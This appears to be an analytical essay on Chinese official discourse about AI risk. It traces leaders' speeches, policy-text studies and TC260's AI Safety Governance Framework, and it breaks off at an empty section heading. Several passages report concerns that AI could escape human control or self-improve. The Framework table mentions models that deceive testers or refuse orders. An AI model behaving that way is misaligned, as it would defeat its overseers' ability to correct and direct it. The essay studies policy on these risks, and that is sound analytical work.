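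Xi used the same three adjectives in October 2018, at the Politburo's first study session on AI, right after asking officials to protect the people's interests and national security. Sheehan concluded that when leaders used the phrase in these years, they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology, not the technical safety of the systems. That reading fits the 2018 summary well but the 2017 plan less well, since the plan's drafters were writing about jobs, law and privacy. In both texts, though, the state controls the technology. The 2021 Five-Year Plan mentioned AI safety technology only briefly.

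### 2023 and 2024: human control

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The release of ChatGPT the next month showed Chinese leaders that their companies had fallen behind. China's economy was also weak. Singer and Sheehan argue that the leadership was now willing to give up some control to catch up.

Xinhua's summary of the Politburo's economic meeting of 28 April 2023 has one sentence on AI, directly after one on electric cars and charging stations. In it, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 (general-purpose AI, or AGI), foster innovation and guard against risks. The Politburo had not spoken of general AI in this way before, and it included a warning from the start, though it named no specific risk. Earlier that month the internet regulator had published draft rules requiring chatbot output to be truthful, so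 most officials probably had content risks in mind.

A text from a month later clearly shows concern for the state's hold on power. On 30 May 2023 the Central National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, called for better security governance of internet data and AI. Xinhua's English summary put this in the same sentence as safeguarding "political security", the Party's term for protecting its own rule.

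Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced that October at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road programme, has a different emphasis. It calls for AI to stay "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) in a passage about developers, who should also make their systems more explainable and predictable and build technology that others can review, monitor and trace. These measures give operators systems they can understand and direct. As a diplomatic text, the Initiative also deals with control over how countries use AI, and a few paragraphs away it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs.

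In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. The official English version of the plenum's decision calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." It appears in a list of public-safety threats, immediately after a call to strengthen cybersecurity, and Sheehan concludes from this placement that it is not about censorship. Leaders had asked for attention to AI's risks before, but this decision called for an institution, and plenum decisions bind every Party body.

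The follow-up texts differ over which risks the plenum meant. All the worries in the official explainer were already in the cabinet's 2017 list, which suggests that the explainer's drafters reused old wording rather than describing a new fear. An opinion article in People's Daily went further, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". The article uses "controllability" to describe a model, no longer an industry, but it has much less authority than the decision it comments on.

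In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden used "control" in a narrower, military sense when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### 2025: brakes and emergency plans

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's "gray rhino" remark, made at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, is one of the most quoted Chinese statements on AI risk. He was talking about competition between countries. He also said that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes are under control, and he wanted governments to be able to restrain a race. Such a race might produce an AI that escapes its makers, but Ding did not describe one, and he was speaking to foreign officials and investors whom China wanted to reassure.

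The Politburo's April 2025 study session introduced the wording that has lasted best. Xi said AI brought unprecedented risks and asked officials to build systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable. In 2017 the cabinet had relied on foresight and guidance to keep AI controllable. Planning for emergency response assumes that something will go wrong despite these precautions. The emergency could be a system that ignores its operators, a cyberattack on a power grid or a flood of faked videos, and Xinhua's summary does not give any of these priority.

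Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the leaders that day. A talk he gave in Shanghai three months later is some evidence of what they may have heard. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), he argued that AI was beginning to improve itself and that, once it ran its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia noted that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of the most advanced systems. It is not known whether he told the Politburo the same thing. If he did, the leaders heard about runaway self-improvement before they approved a summary that doesn't mention it.

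Premier Li Qiang opened the same Shanghai conference. Geopolitechs (2025) lists his suggestions: make AI accessible to all, cooperate on innovation, and govern AI jointly so that it benefits humanity. Concordia's staff, who attended, reported that Li said AI's risks were "drawing widespread attention" and argued that humanity should always control the technology. The point about control repeats the Initiative's wording, and "control" again means that people direct AI. The official summary closely resembled that of his 2024 speech. His full remarks, which the government never published, covered some of the topics in more depth.

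The same happened that week when Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who had been warning publicly about loss of control, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. According to the official account, Chen spoke of coordinating development with safety. The account does not record which dangers the two discussed.

### January 2026: the phrase Xinhua left out

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", which include quantum technology, biomanufacturing, nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces and embodied AI, meaning AI in robots. Yu Xiaohui, head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, gave the lecture. Xinhua published a summary the next day, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, translated in *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*.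 On danger, Xi asked officials only to "guard against related risks". Foreign analysts focused on other aspects of the session. Asia Society's *China 5* treated it as a correction to industrial policy after years of scattered funding and wasteful duplication between regions.

Four months later the Party's theory journal printed the whole speech as *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Forward-looking planning and development of future industries"), in an issue that Sinocism's *Qiushi 2026 Issue 11* (2026) dates to 1 June. In place of "related risks", Xi (2026) asked officials to prepare for new types of risk, and gave three examples: technology out of control (技术失控), breakdowns in ethics, and abuse of data. The sentence is in the last of his five points, on governance, and repeats the April 2025 formula of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response character for character.

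The June text of Xi's January speech contains the earliest known use of 失控 ("out of control") in his own texts on new technology. The phrase "technology out of control" describes the technology itself escaping control, so it is closer to the idea of AI escaping human direction than any of the leadership's earlier wording. But it covers every industry on the agenda, and could equally apply to an engineered microbe. Xi's remedy was regulation that leaves companies room while still managing them well, which again concerns state control. Party editors can also revise a speech before publishing it, so the June text does not prove that Xi used these words in January.

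For four months, the summary gave only "related risks" in place of a list that began with technology out of control. Xinhua's summaries of the 2018, 2023 and 2025 meetings may also have left out such lists, or there may have been none to leave out.

By contrast, the Five-Year Plan that the national legislature approved in March names few specific dangers. Data abuse is the only one of the three Xi had listed in January that it includes. AI Safety in China suggests a benign explanation, that general mechanisms suit a five-year plan better than specific threats do. The mechanisms in the plan, "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", are again close to the April 2025 wording. The drafters also mentioned jobs several times, asking officials to monitor AI's effect on the labour market, help people keep their posts and retrain those who lose them. Employment was the cabinet's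 near-term worry in 2017, and it still takes up more of the 2026 plan than any catastrophe.

In the yearly work report at the same meetings, Li Qiang called for "improving AI governance", the first time the subject had appeared in that report. The industry minister told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people". That remark has only a minister's authority, but it shows that officials also talk about human control at home, not only to foreign audiences.

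### Two speeches in July 2026

In a speech to the country's leading scientists and engineers on 8 July, Xi said that the "double-edged sword" (双刃剑) effect of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming more and more apparent as they spread faster (full Chinese text in Hubei Daily 2026). The remark came in the last of his six points, on ethics and safety. According to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), the tone had changed from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

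Trivium is right about the tense. In January Xi asked officials to prepare for risks, and in July he described effects that people could already see. But "double-edged sword" also implies benefits, and the sentence covers other technologies as well as AI. Xi followed it with a call for science that is "safe and controllable" (安全可控) and did not use 失控 ("loss of control"). He also asked for better protection of key sites and facilities, which suggests concern about attack or sabotage. The metaphor may have come from Yu Xiaohui, who had used it about AI in Shanghai a year earlier and then lectured the Politburo in January, but it is so common that this is weak evidence.

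In the same point Xi told officials to publicise Chinese proposals widely and to raise the country's influence over international rules. This is unusually direct evidence for analysts who think safety talk is a way to win influence abroad, because Xi was addressing a Chinese audience and treated a larger say in the world's rules as part of the work of ethics and safety. Xinhua's Chinese summary kept the instruction to publicise the proposals but left out the one about influence. Its English summary, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), omitted both, and neither summary mentioned the double-edged sword. Xinhua had released the full Chinese text the same day, so the omissions were more a matter of length than concealment, but foreign readers who relied on the English summary would have missed these lines.

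Nine days later Xi (2026) addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with representatives of foreign governments in the audience. Near the start of *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, he asked how people should get along with thinking machines. In the second of his four proposals, on risk, he urged every country to take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously, build the now familiar systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response, prevent misuse, and ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the same passage he criticised governments that stretch the concept of national security, a standard Chinese complaint about American export controls.

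Xi mentioned loss of control only in the closing remarks. In the official English version, he urges the world to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese version, Xi (2026), *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Joining hands to build a just and equitable system for global AI governance"), is more urgent. It says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures that prevent loss of control (防范失控). But the same sentence also asks regulators to judge the extent of their intervention precisely, which a company could fairly read as a promise not to intervene too much.

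Elsewhere the English makes Xi sound keener on safety than the Chinese does. In the passage on China's own policy, the Chinese text says that the country gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The official translation, "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", drops the equal weight. "Secondary" is also a poor translation of 衍生, which means "derived" and doesn't imply that the risks are less important. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) translates the pair as "intrinsic and derivative". Intrinsic risks come from flaws in the technology itself and derivative risks come from its use, a distinction the regulator's AI Safety Governance Framework also draws.

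Xi's proposals for all countries include keeping AI under human control. But when he discussed China's laws and policies in the same speech, he returned to the 2017 wording, "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). So the new vocabulary had not replaced the old at home.

The phrase "human control" came from the science ministry's expert committee and passed into diplomacy, while "loss of control" (失控) came from technical risk lists and reached Xi's texts only in 2026. Reuters' article correctly describes loss of control as rising from the regulator's frameworks of 2024 and 2025 into "China's highest-level political messaging". But the phrase it quotes as proof, "always remain under human control", did not follow that path, because Xi had put it in his Initiative eleven months before the first Framework came out.

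### What the experts made of the Shanghai speech

The five contributors to the DigiChina forum on the speech mostly agree about what Xi said, but they disagree about whom he was addressing, which affects how they interpret "control".

Xiaomeng Lu saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" because risk no longer came near the end. The other texts of 2026 support only part of this. Risk was the fifth of five points in January and the sixth of six on 8 July, and it moved up to second only when Xi had foreigners in the audience. This fits Lu's own explanation, the need for credibility abroad, better than it fits a change of priorities at home. Lu also cites the 8 July speech as evidence because Xi gave ethics and safety a whole numbered point there, although it was the last one.

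Rebecca Arcesati interpreted Xi's remarks as part of a vision that the leadership has developed over a decade, in which people and intelligent machines work together and drive growth. On this reading, Xi cares about control because the plan depends on people trusting robots enough to put them into factories and hospitals. That would explain why he could ask how to get along with thinking machines and, a few minutes later, call AI a "trusted tool". It would also mean that "loss of control" may cover any failure serious enough to spoil the plan, not just a machine that seeks power.

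Kendra Schaefer paid more attention to Xi's continued support for open source, which he encouraged in his first proposal. Schaefer points out that the risks of releasing models grow as the models become more powerful. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them. Schaefer thinks that Xi is unwilling to lose a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. If so, he put influence and growth ahead of preventing loss of control in the one part of the speech where these aims clearly conflict. Chinese developers would dispute that they conflict. According to Reuters, they defend open models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them.

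Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, thinks Xi's intended audience was developing countries. He devoted one of his proposals to protecting the diversity of civilisations and promised 5,000 training places. China offers these governments sovereignty over the AI used on their territory, meaning control by states. Costigan doubts that Beijing would honour this principle where it disliked the result. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models.

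Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, went to the smaller sessions, where speakers discussed how to govern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. They asked whether an agent should have legal status and liability, and whether a humanoid robot should carry an identity number from the factory to the end of its life so that its safety could be monitored in real time. Proposals like these combine the two meanings of control, since the state would register and watch the machines to stop them from misbehaving. Sacks observed that officials on the main stage use careful language that companies then have to interpret. Companies may therefore determine much of what "loss of control" means in practice, though Xi's drafters chose the phrase.

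Xi very probably meant the narrower sense, AI that people can no longer direct. He was speaking of the pace of AI, and in the next sentence he asked for "human wisdom and international consensus" to guide it. Neither sentence mentions the Party or the Chinese state. The speech does not show how far he thinks this could go, from a faulty agent that deletes a company's files to a system that no government can shut down.

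### Since July

The strongest warnings of the autumn came from below the top leadership, in the state security minister's September essay and the November Qiushi essay on threats to human survival. Xi himself returned to older wording. He spoke to Asia-Pacific business leaders in Shenzhen on 18 November (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*), and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti's *Си Цзиньпин призвал развивать партнерство в сфере технологических инноваций* (2026) summarized his message on AI as deeper cooperation. A day later, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi urged the United States and China to deal with AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control.

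Leaders have used "under human control" in speeches for three years with little variation, mostly before foreign audiences. The formula of monitoring, warning and emergency response went from a study session into a Five-Year Plan in less than a year. By the tests analysts of Party language use, both are well on the way to becoming set phrases. "Loss of control" is less established. Xi has used it once about technology in general and once about AI, in different forms, and neither the Third Plenum's decision nor the Five-Year Plan contains it. The next collective text of the highest rank will be the report to the Party Congress due in 2027.

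## What studies of policy documents find

Speeches and plans by the top leadership are a small part of what the Chinese state writes about AI. Researchers have also analysed larger collections of rules, standards, ministry plans and company papers, some by labelling passages by hand and others with software. They find that these documents are mostly about growth, data, online content and China's place in the world, and rarely mention AI escaping human control. How often they find it mentioned depends partly on which documents they chose and what their methods could detect.

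### Weapons and loss of control in hand-coded documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese documents with 14 American ones in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They collected the documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages and marked every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI. This gave them 430 quotations, 241 of them from Chinese documents. They sorted the quotations with categories adapted from a CSET database of AI laws and policies. They added "dangerous capabilities" as a risk category and the use of AI to improve safety as a governance category. Dangerous capabilities include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion, and AI that acts autonomously or copies itself.

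Two of the researchers separately graded how far the two countries' documents overlapped in each category, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. They graded overlap as strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding of a risk, moderate if there was some overlap but also key differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

The researchers reported no formal agreement score. They argued that this kind of coding is inherently interpretive, so they relied on standard definitions, team discussion of doubtful passages and an editor's spot checks. Readers therefore can't tell whether the two graders chose "moderate" independently or settled on it as a compromise. The researchers could have calculated kappa from the separate grades, though with only 21 categories of risk and governance it would have been a rough figure.

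Overlap between Chinese and American documents was strong on user transparency and reliability, weak on privacy, and moderate on the other five risks, including dangerous capabilities. But the moderate rating for dangerous capabilities combines quite different results. Overlap was fairly strong on chemical and biological weapons, although Chinese documents mentioned them less often. There was some common ground on cyberattacks, since a TC260 standard mentioned that people might use AI to write malware. Chinese documents showed little recognition of persuasion as a dangerous capability. There was only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades human control, and American documents discussed this risk far more.

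Chinese testers also understood the weapons risk differently from the US government. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research institute, was testing models on more than 20 items, including hazardous chemicals, which it listed under content security as a violation of laws and regulations, alongside gambling and pornography. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI focused instead on how much AI adds to what a would-be attacker can already find on the internet. A chatbot could pass the first kind of test and fail the second if it refused to give a recipe for a toxin but could help a trained chemist fix a failed synthesis. The academy later renamed the category "bottom lines/red lines", which at least separates the item from ordinary censorship.

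The 2024 version of TC260's requirements for generative AI mentioned using AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped this. TC260 also listed such weapons in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, so officials had not necessarily stopped worrying about them. The drafters may have decided that a standard for public chatbots was the wrong place to mention them. Either way, companies lost a specific reference to these weapons in the document they had to work with.

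A collection of public statements by scientists, officials and standards bodies gave a more alarming picture. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) looked for Chinese statements using terms such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐). They concluded that Chinese discourse clearly acknowledged long-term dangers from advanced AI. They prioritised statements that acknowledged such dangers and said their search was not systematic, so it can show that such statements exist, but not how common they are.

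Wasil and Durgin's most useful quotation comes from the February 2024 requirements in which TC260 told companies to be cautious with models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". They also quoted the same document's rule on forbidden speech, under which a company must suspend a user who enters illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in one day. An inspector can check whether a company follows that rule, but the call for caution about self-replication has no threshold or test. A researcher who coded each passage with a single mark would miss this difference.

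The collection that Siddiqui and colleagues used has two larger weaknesses as evidence of official priorities. First, companies wrote 13 of the 30 Chinese documents and supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations, while the Party and the state together supplied 82, about a third. Siddiqui and colleagues included company papers because companies help to write standards and because their papers show how they apply regulations. That makes sense for finding topics for dialogue, but a Tencent white paper is poor evidence of what ministries fear. Second, Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations to concentrate on what each country tells its own public. Chinese leaders have used "under human control" mostly when speaking to foreign audiences, so this choice probably made the idea look rarer.

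The second weakness is that none of the eight risk categories covers politically forbidden content or job losses, so the study can't show how loss of control ranks against the two dangers many analysts put first. The grades also measure how similar the two countries' documents are, not how much either country cares about each risk. On the American side, 161 of the 189 quotations came from the executive branch, many from Biden's executive order, which Donald Trump has since rescinded.

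Amiel's (2025) Leiden University thesis, *The Ideological Infrastructure of Chinese AI*, codes 15 central-government documents from 2022 and 2023 for political control. The documents include regulations, official question-and-answer sheets and foreign ministry papers. Amiel labelled passages on national security, social governance, the economy and nationalism. He treated the Party's set phrases as categories and looked for the duties that rules attached to them. "Core Socialist Values", for example, becomes a requirement for how platforms rank, label and moderate content. Oversight was heaviest for systems able to shape public opinion or mobilise people.

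Amiel's finding helps to explain the gap that Siddiqui and colleagues found on persuasion. American laboratories treat mass persuasion as a dangerous capability, while Chinese regulators were already treating it as a matter of public opinion under rules that predate chatbots. Siddiqui and colleagues also suggested that AI persuasion may already worry the Chinese state. But the prominence of public opinion in Amiel's results is partly due to the study's design, which had no category for catastrophic risk and covered years when the main rules were about recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots.

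### Sovereignty in a topic model

Hand coding is slow, so Hung (2025), in *Exploring China's cyber sovereignty concept and artificial intelligence governance model*, used topic models to study whether China was applying its idea of cyber sovereignty to AI. Cyber sovereignty is the principle that each state controls the internet on its own territory. The texts came from Chinese government websites and included state media articles shared there. Hung searched American agencies' websites with the same keywords for comparison. The searches ran up to 21 November 2023, and removing duplicates and irrelevant pages left 689 texts.

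Hung ran 18 models, two for each combination of three groups of texts (Chinese-language, English-language Chinese, and American) and three subjects (internet governance, cyber sovereignty and AI). The first model in each pair used the full texts, and the second used only the sentences containing a keyword and the sentences on either side. The shortened version matters because a long government document may mention AI only in passing. Hung read the ten documents in which each topic was most prominent before naming it.

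In the Chinese texts about the internet, sovereignty was at the centre and closely tied to national security. The AI texts were different. The full Chinese-language documents produced two relevant themes, the ethics of AI research and the idea that regulating generative AI is as important as developing it. The shortened versions produced more:

- developing AI while keeping it safe
- humanity's shared destiny
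- international cooperation
- particular risks, namely ethics, data security and the "black box" problem that people can't see how a model reaches its answers
- a fairer say for all countries in making the rules

The English-language texts added the trustworthiness of AI content and data. The American texts were mainly about bias, discrimination and technical standards.

Hung acknowledged that sovereignty "does not form a topic" in the Chinese AI texts, but inferred from their emphasis on national security, cooperation between governments and equal rights for states that China was extending its sovereignty doctrine to AI. This inference is reasonable but weaker than the finding about the internet, because a country could also demand an equal say in global rules to gain influence abroad, whatever its view of state control at home.

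No topic was about loss of control, but the method was very unlikely to find one because Hung dropped every word that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of the documents before running the models. Hung also set aside topics on military uses, economic development and domestic problems such as fraud, so the results couldn't include AI weapons or unemployment either.

### Word counts in central policies

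Zhang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Structural consistency in AI governance* (PLOS ONE), collected 54 policies, all issued by central bodies between 2016 and 31 August 2025 and still in force. They took plans, opinions, guidelines and notices from the government's website and a legal database. They excluded leaders' speeches and meeting summaries, and therefore the Politburo study sessions, which supplied much of the leadership's wording on risk.

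The most frequent terms were "artificial intelligence", "technology", "data", "development", "application" and "intelligence". The next most frequent were "service", "capacity building", "innovation", "platform", "system", "security" (安全, anquan) and "management". In a map of which terms appeared together, "technology", "application", "development" and "innovation" were in the middle and "risk" was at the edge.

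The 20 most common words in the 54 documents are good evidence that central AI policy is mostly industrial policy, but they reveal little about which risks matter to policymakers. The collection includes Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks for AI to stay under human control, but a phrase from one short text can't reach the top 20 when many of the other documents are long plans for industry. The selection of documents also tilted the list toward industry, because the researchers kept only those that gave strategic guidance, built institutions or supported industry.

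Zhang, Zhang and Wang also scored five of the policies on how complete and consistent their design was. They answered 43 yes-or-no questions about each policy, grouped into nine dimensions such as content, incentives and target audience. The reported scores fit this formula:

Score = (10 / 9) × (sum, over the nine dimensions, of the share of questions answered "yes")

| Policy | Score out of 10 |
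|---|---|
| State Council's "AI Plus" opinions, 2025 | 9.07 |
| Guidance on new uses for AI, 2022 | 7.12 |
| Rules for generative AI, 2023 | 6.84 |
| Notice on AI demonstration projects, 2022 | 5.84 |
| Notice on AI education in schools, 2024 | 5.67 |

The policies score 6.91 on average. The scores have almost nothing to do with safety, because only one of the 43 questions concerns risk governance and a "yes" adds less than 0.2 points. A policy gets the same credit for warning about leaked customer records as for warning about machines that resist shutdown. The binding rules on chatbots therefore score below a plan to spread AI through the economy, even though they discuss harm more than most Chinese AI policies do.

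The scores are given to two decimal places, but they are also less exact than they look. For the demonstration projects notice, the published answers are "yes" to all six questions on content, which should give that dimension a score of 1.00, but the score sheet gives 0.83. Five documents are also too few to support the study's conclusions about the whole Chinese policy system.

*Quantitative evaluation of China's artificial intelligence policies* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), from the same university in Macao, also counted frequent words in Chinese AI policies and scored policies with the same kind of index. It found weaknesses in legal protection and the regulation of ethics. It has the same limits as a guide to risk, because its index measures how a policy is designed and not which dangers worried its writers.

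Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used a method that is closer to the question. They took official texts from China, the United States and the European Union for 2023 to 2025 and measured which words appear near "safety". To do this, they moved a window of 15 words along each text and compared how often two words shared a window with how often they would do so by chance:

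NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the words appear together no more often than they would by chance, and a score of 1 means they always appear together.

In the Chinese texts, anquan appeared 196 times and was linked to more words than any other term. Its closest neighbour was "stability" (稳定), with a score of 0.24. In the European texts, "safety" was closest to "health", and in the American ones, to "robustness". Guo and Zhang concluded that anquan in Chinese AI policy in practice means social order, and that the three governments are using one word for regulating different things.

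Little text supports this. The published figures imply that the Chinese collection had only about 6,200 words after cleaning, and that anquan appeared in more than a third of all windows. "Stability" (稳定) appeared in 135 windows, which is what nine uses of the word would produce. Anquan appeared in 128 of those windows, compared with about 50 expected by chance. The association is real, but nine uses are too few to establish what anquan means across Chinese policy, especially as 稳定 can also describe a service that runs without interruption. The American result is weaker still, because it appears to depend on a single use of "robustness".

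Words for generating, labelling and identifying content were also central to the Chinese network. Guo and Zhang take this as a sign that the state's main object of control is the flow of information. That agrees with Amiel's reading of the earlier rules, but the collection is so small that one document could have a large effect. The March 2025 labelling rules, for example, are entirely about adding identifiers to AI-generated content. Guo and Zhang's list of leading Chinese words includes no term for loss of control, but every word on it occurs at least 17 times, so a danger that officials mentioned ten times could still be missing.

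### How a count of anquan misleads

An invented passage, written in the style of a ministry notice, shows what these methods can lose:

要维护政治安全，防止生成违法内容；落实数据安全责任，防止用户信息泄露；运用人工智能提高食品安全检测水平；加强模型安全测试，防止系统脱离人类控制。

| Clause in English | Sense of anquan | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard political security and prevent the generation of illegal content | Security of Party rule | Dissent |
| Enforce responsibility for data security and prevent leaks of user information | Protection from theft or exposure | Loss of privacy |
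| Use AI to improve food-safety testing | Protection from contaminated food | None from AI, which is the remedy |
| Strengthen model-safety tests and prevent systems from breaking away from human control | Safety of the AI system | Loss of control |

A keyword count would find anquan four times, but the word means "AI safety" in only one of them, or perhaps two if leaks count. A search for 失控 would find nothing, because the last clause uses 脱离人类控制 instead, as does the heading in Framework 2.0.

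Suppose the ministry revises the notice a year later and replaces the last clause with 健全安全制度，压实安全责任 ("improve security systems and enforce security responsibilities"). The count of anquan rises from four to five, although the notice no longer mentions AI escaping human control. An analyst who saw only the totals would report growing concern about AI safety.

The other methods do little better. The revised notice would still score "yes" on the PLOS ONE index's risk question, because it still warns about leaks. In the original, a 15-word window ending at "control" would include "food safety", so the two would count as neighbours.

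A person reading the notice would see the change immediately but would still need suitable categories. Using Siddiqui and colleagues' eight risks, a coder would label the second clause as privacy and the fourth as dangerous capabilities, but would have no obvious label for political security, which the invented ministry put first.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, point out that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI anquan (safety or security) incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. Listing them with earthquakes supports that reading, but the same list includes network data security, and the entry doesn't show whether the drafters had in mind a runaway AI system, a crippled power grid or a large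 data leak.

### What the studies agree on, and the documents they lack

Central AI policies up to 2025 were mostly about building and using the technology, and binding rules were mostly about content, data and the duties of companies. Studies using quite different document collections and methods support both points. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, who read the 2025 documents without counting words, similarly found that regulation mainly targeted content and security harms, while weapons and loss of human control appeared in the non-binding Framework. They were arguing that Chinese companies should adopt safety policies for the most advanced models, so they had good reason to look for signs of official interest in catastrophic risks.

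There is good evidence that loss of control was a rare subject in early 2024, because Siddiqui and colleagues looked for it by hand and found little. The evidence for later years is much weaker, because the software-based studies could easily have missed the subject and none of the studies specifically counted loss-of-control language. A useful count would need to include 失控 ("loss of control"), "breaking away from human control" and the official formula "always under human control", and record whether each text was binding.

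The collections are also out of date:

| Study | Texts end | Examples of later documents |
|---|---|---|
| Amiel | 2023 | TC260's February 2024 requirements for generative AI |
| Hung | November 2023 | The same requirements |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | April 2024 | The Third Plenum decision; the first version of the Framework |
| Zhang, Zhang and Wang | August 2025 | Framework 2.0; the October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law |
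| Guo and Zhang | 2025 | The 2026 Five-Year Plan |

Some of the missing texts directly concern loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control in Framework 2.0, which TC260 issued two weeks after the PLOS ONE collection closed. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues did cover the revised Cybersecurity Law, which is a law rather than guidance and added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

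None of the collections includes anything from 2026. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents, lists five major additions between April and October of that year. They are rules on AI services that imitate human personalities, opinions on AI agents, a plan for AI in the software industry, Framework 3.0, and opinions on protecting employment as AI spreads. Including them could change the findings in more than one way, since the employment opinions would give more weight to jobs and Framework 3.0 would give more to loss of control. An updated PLOS ONE study would include most of these documents, but it would still leave out Xi's July 2026 call to "forestall loss of control" because the study excludes speeches.

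## How experts and standards bodies rank the risks

China's standards committee TC260 publishes the most detailed official list of AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework, and has rewritten it every September since 2024. Each version has been more specific than the last about AI escaping human control, but the list doesn't show which risks its drafters consider most urgent. When Chinese experts ranked AI risks in two exercises, they placed the gravest below familiar harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and leaked data.

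### The Framework from 1.0 to 3.0

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework sorts risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, application risks from the way people use it, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society. The internet regulator, the CAC, guides the drafting. For version 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, along with research institutes and companies. The acknowledgements in version 2.0 included Alibaba and Huawei. Regulators, scientists and companies therefore probably all have to agree before a new risk is added.

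| Risk | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Deepfakes that mislead or defraud | Remains a central concern | Illegal output also treated as a result of attacks and bad training data |
| Jobs | AI changes "views on employment" | Demand for traditional labour falls | Effects on social structure remain a derivative risk |
| Weapons knowledge | AI could help malicious people obtain it | Terrorists could retrieve it through a model | Call for shared norms on catastrophic risks |
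| Loss of control | A future AI might compete with humans | New principle and emergency brakes | Models that deceive testers or refuse orders |
| Self-accelerating AI | Self-replication, with no sudden leap | A sudden "leap" in intelligence | Self-improvement already visible |

Content control has changed least. Sheehan and Singer found an "unwavering focus" on it in version 2.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, and the first standards based on the Framework to take effect covered the labelling of AI-generated content. Version 3.0 (2026) also links illegal content to technical defects. An attacker can get instructions past a model's safeguards and make it produce illegal information. False or biased training data can have the same effect, so making models more secure can also help control content.

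TC260 went from a vague remark about jobs in version 1.0 of the Framework to a forecast in version 2.0 that workers would lose out. In version 1.0 it wrote that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". In version 2.0 it wrote that "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished" and that demand for traditional labour was falling significantly as a result. Version 1.0 already had a category for derivative risks and, as Geopolitechs noted, included jobs in it. However, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 2.0 expanded the Framework to cover derivative risks such as employment.

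Version 1.0 also covered weapons. In 2.0, TC260 described how a terrorist might get help from a model that can look up documents while it answers. One of its remedies was to keep sensitive material out of the training data, but that alone would not stop a model from finding the same material online. Version 3.0 opens its principles with a call to research consensus norms (共识性准则) for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), a phrase broad enough to cover both weapons and loss of control.

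In November 2025, the cabinet's information office, which has more authority than TC260, published an arms control white paper that described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, those with both civilian and military uses, as "increasingly prominent". The paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats did not mention dangers from AI. AI Safety in China suggests that the drafters may simply have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted.

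### From a future AI to present defects

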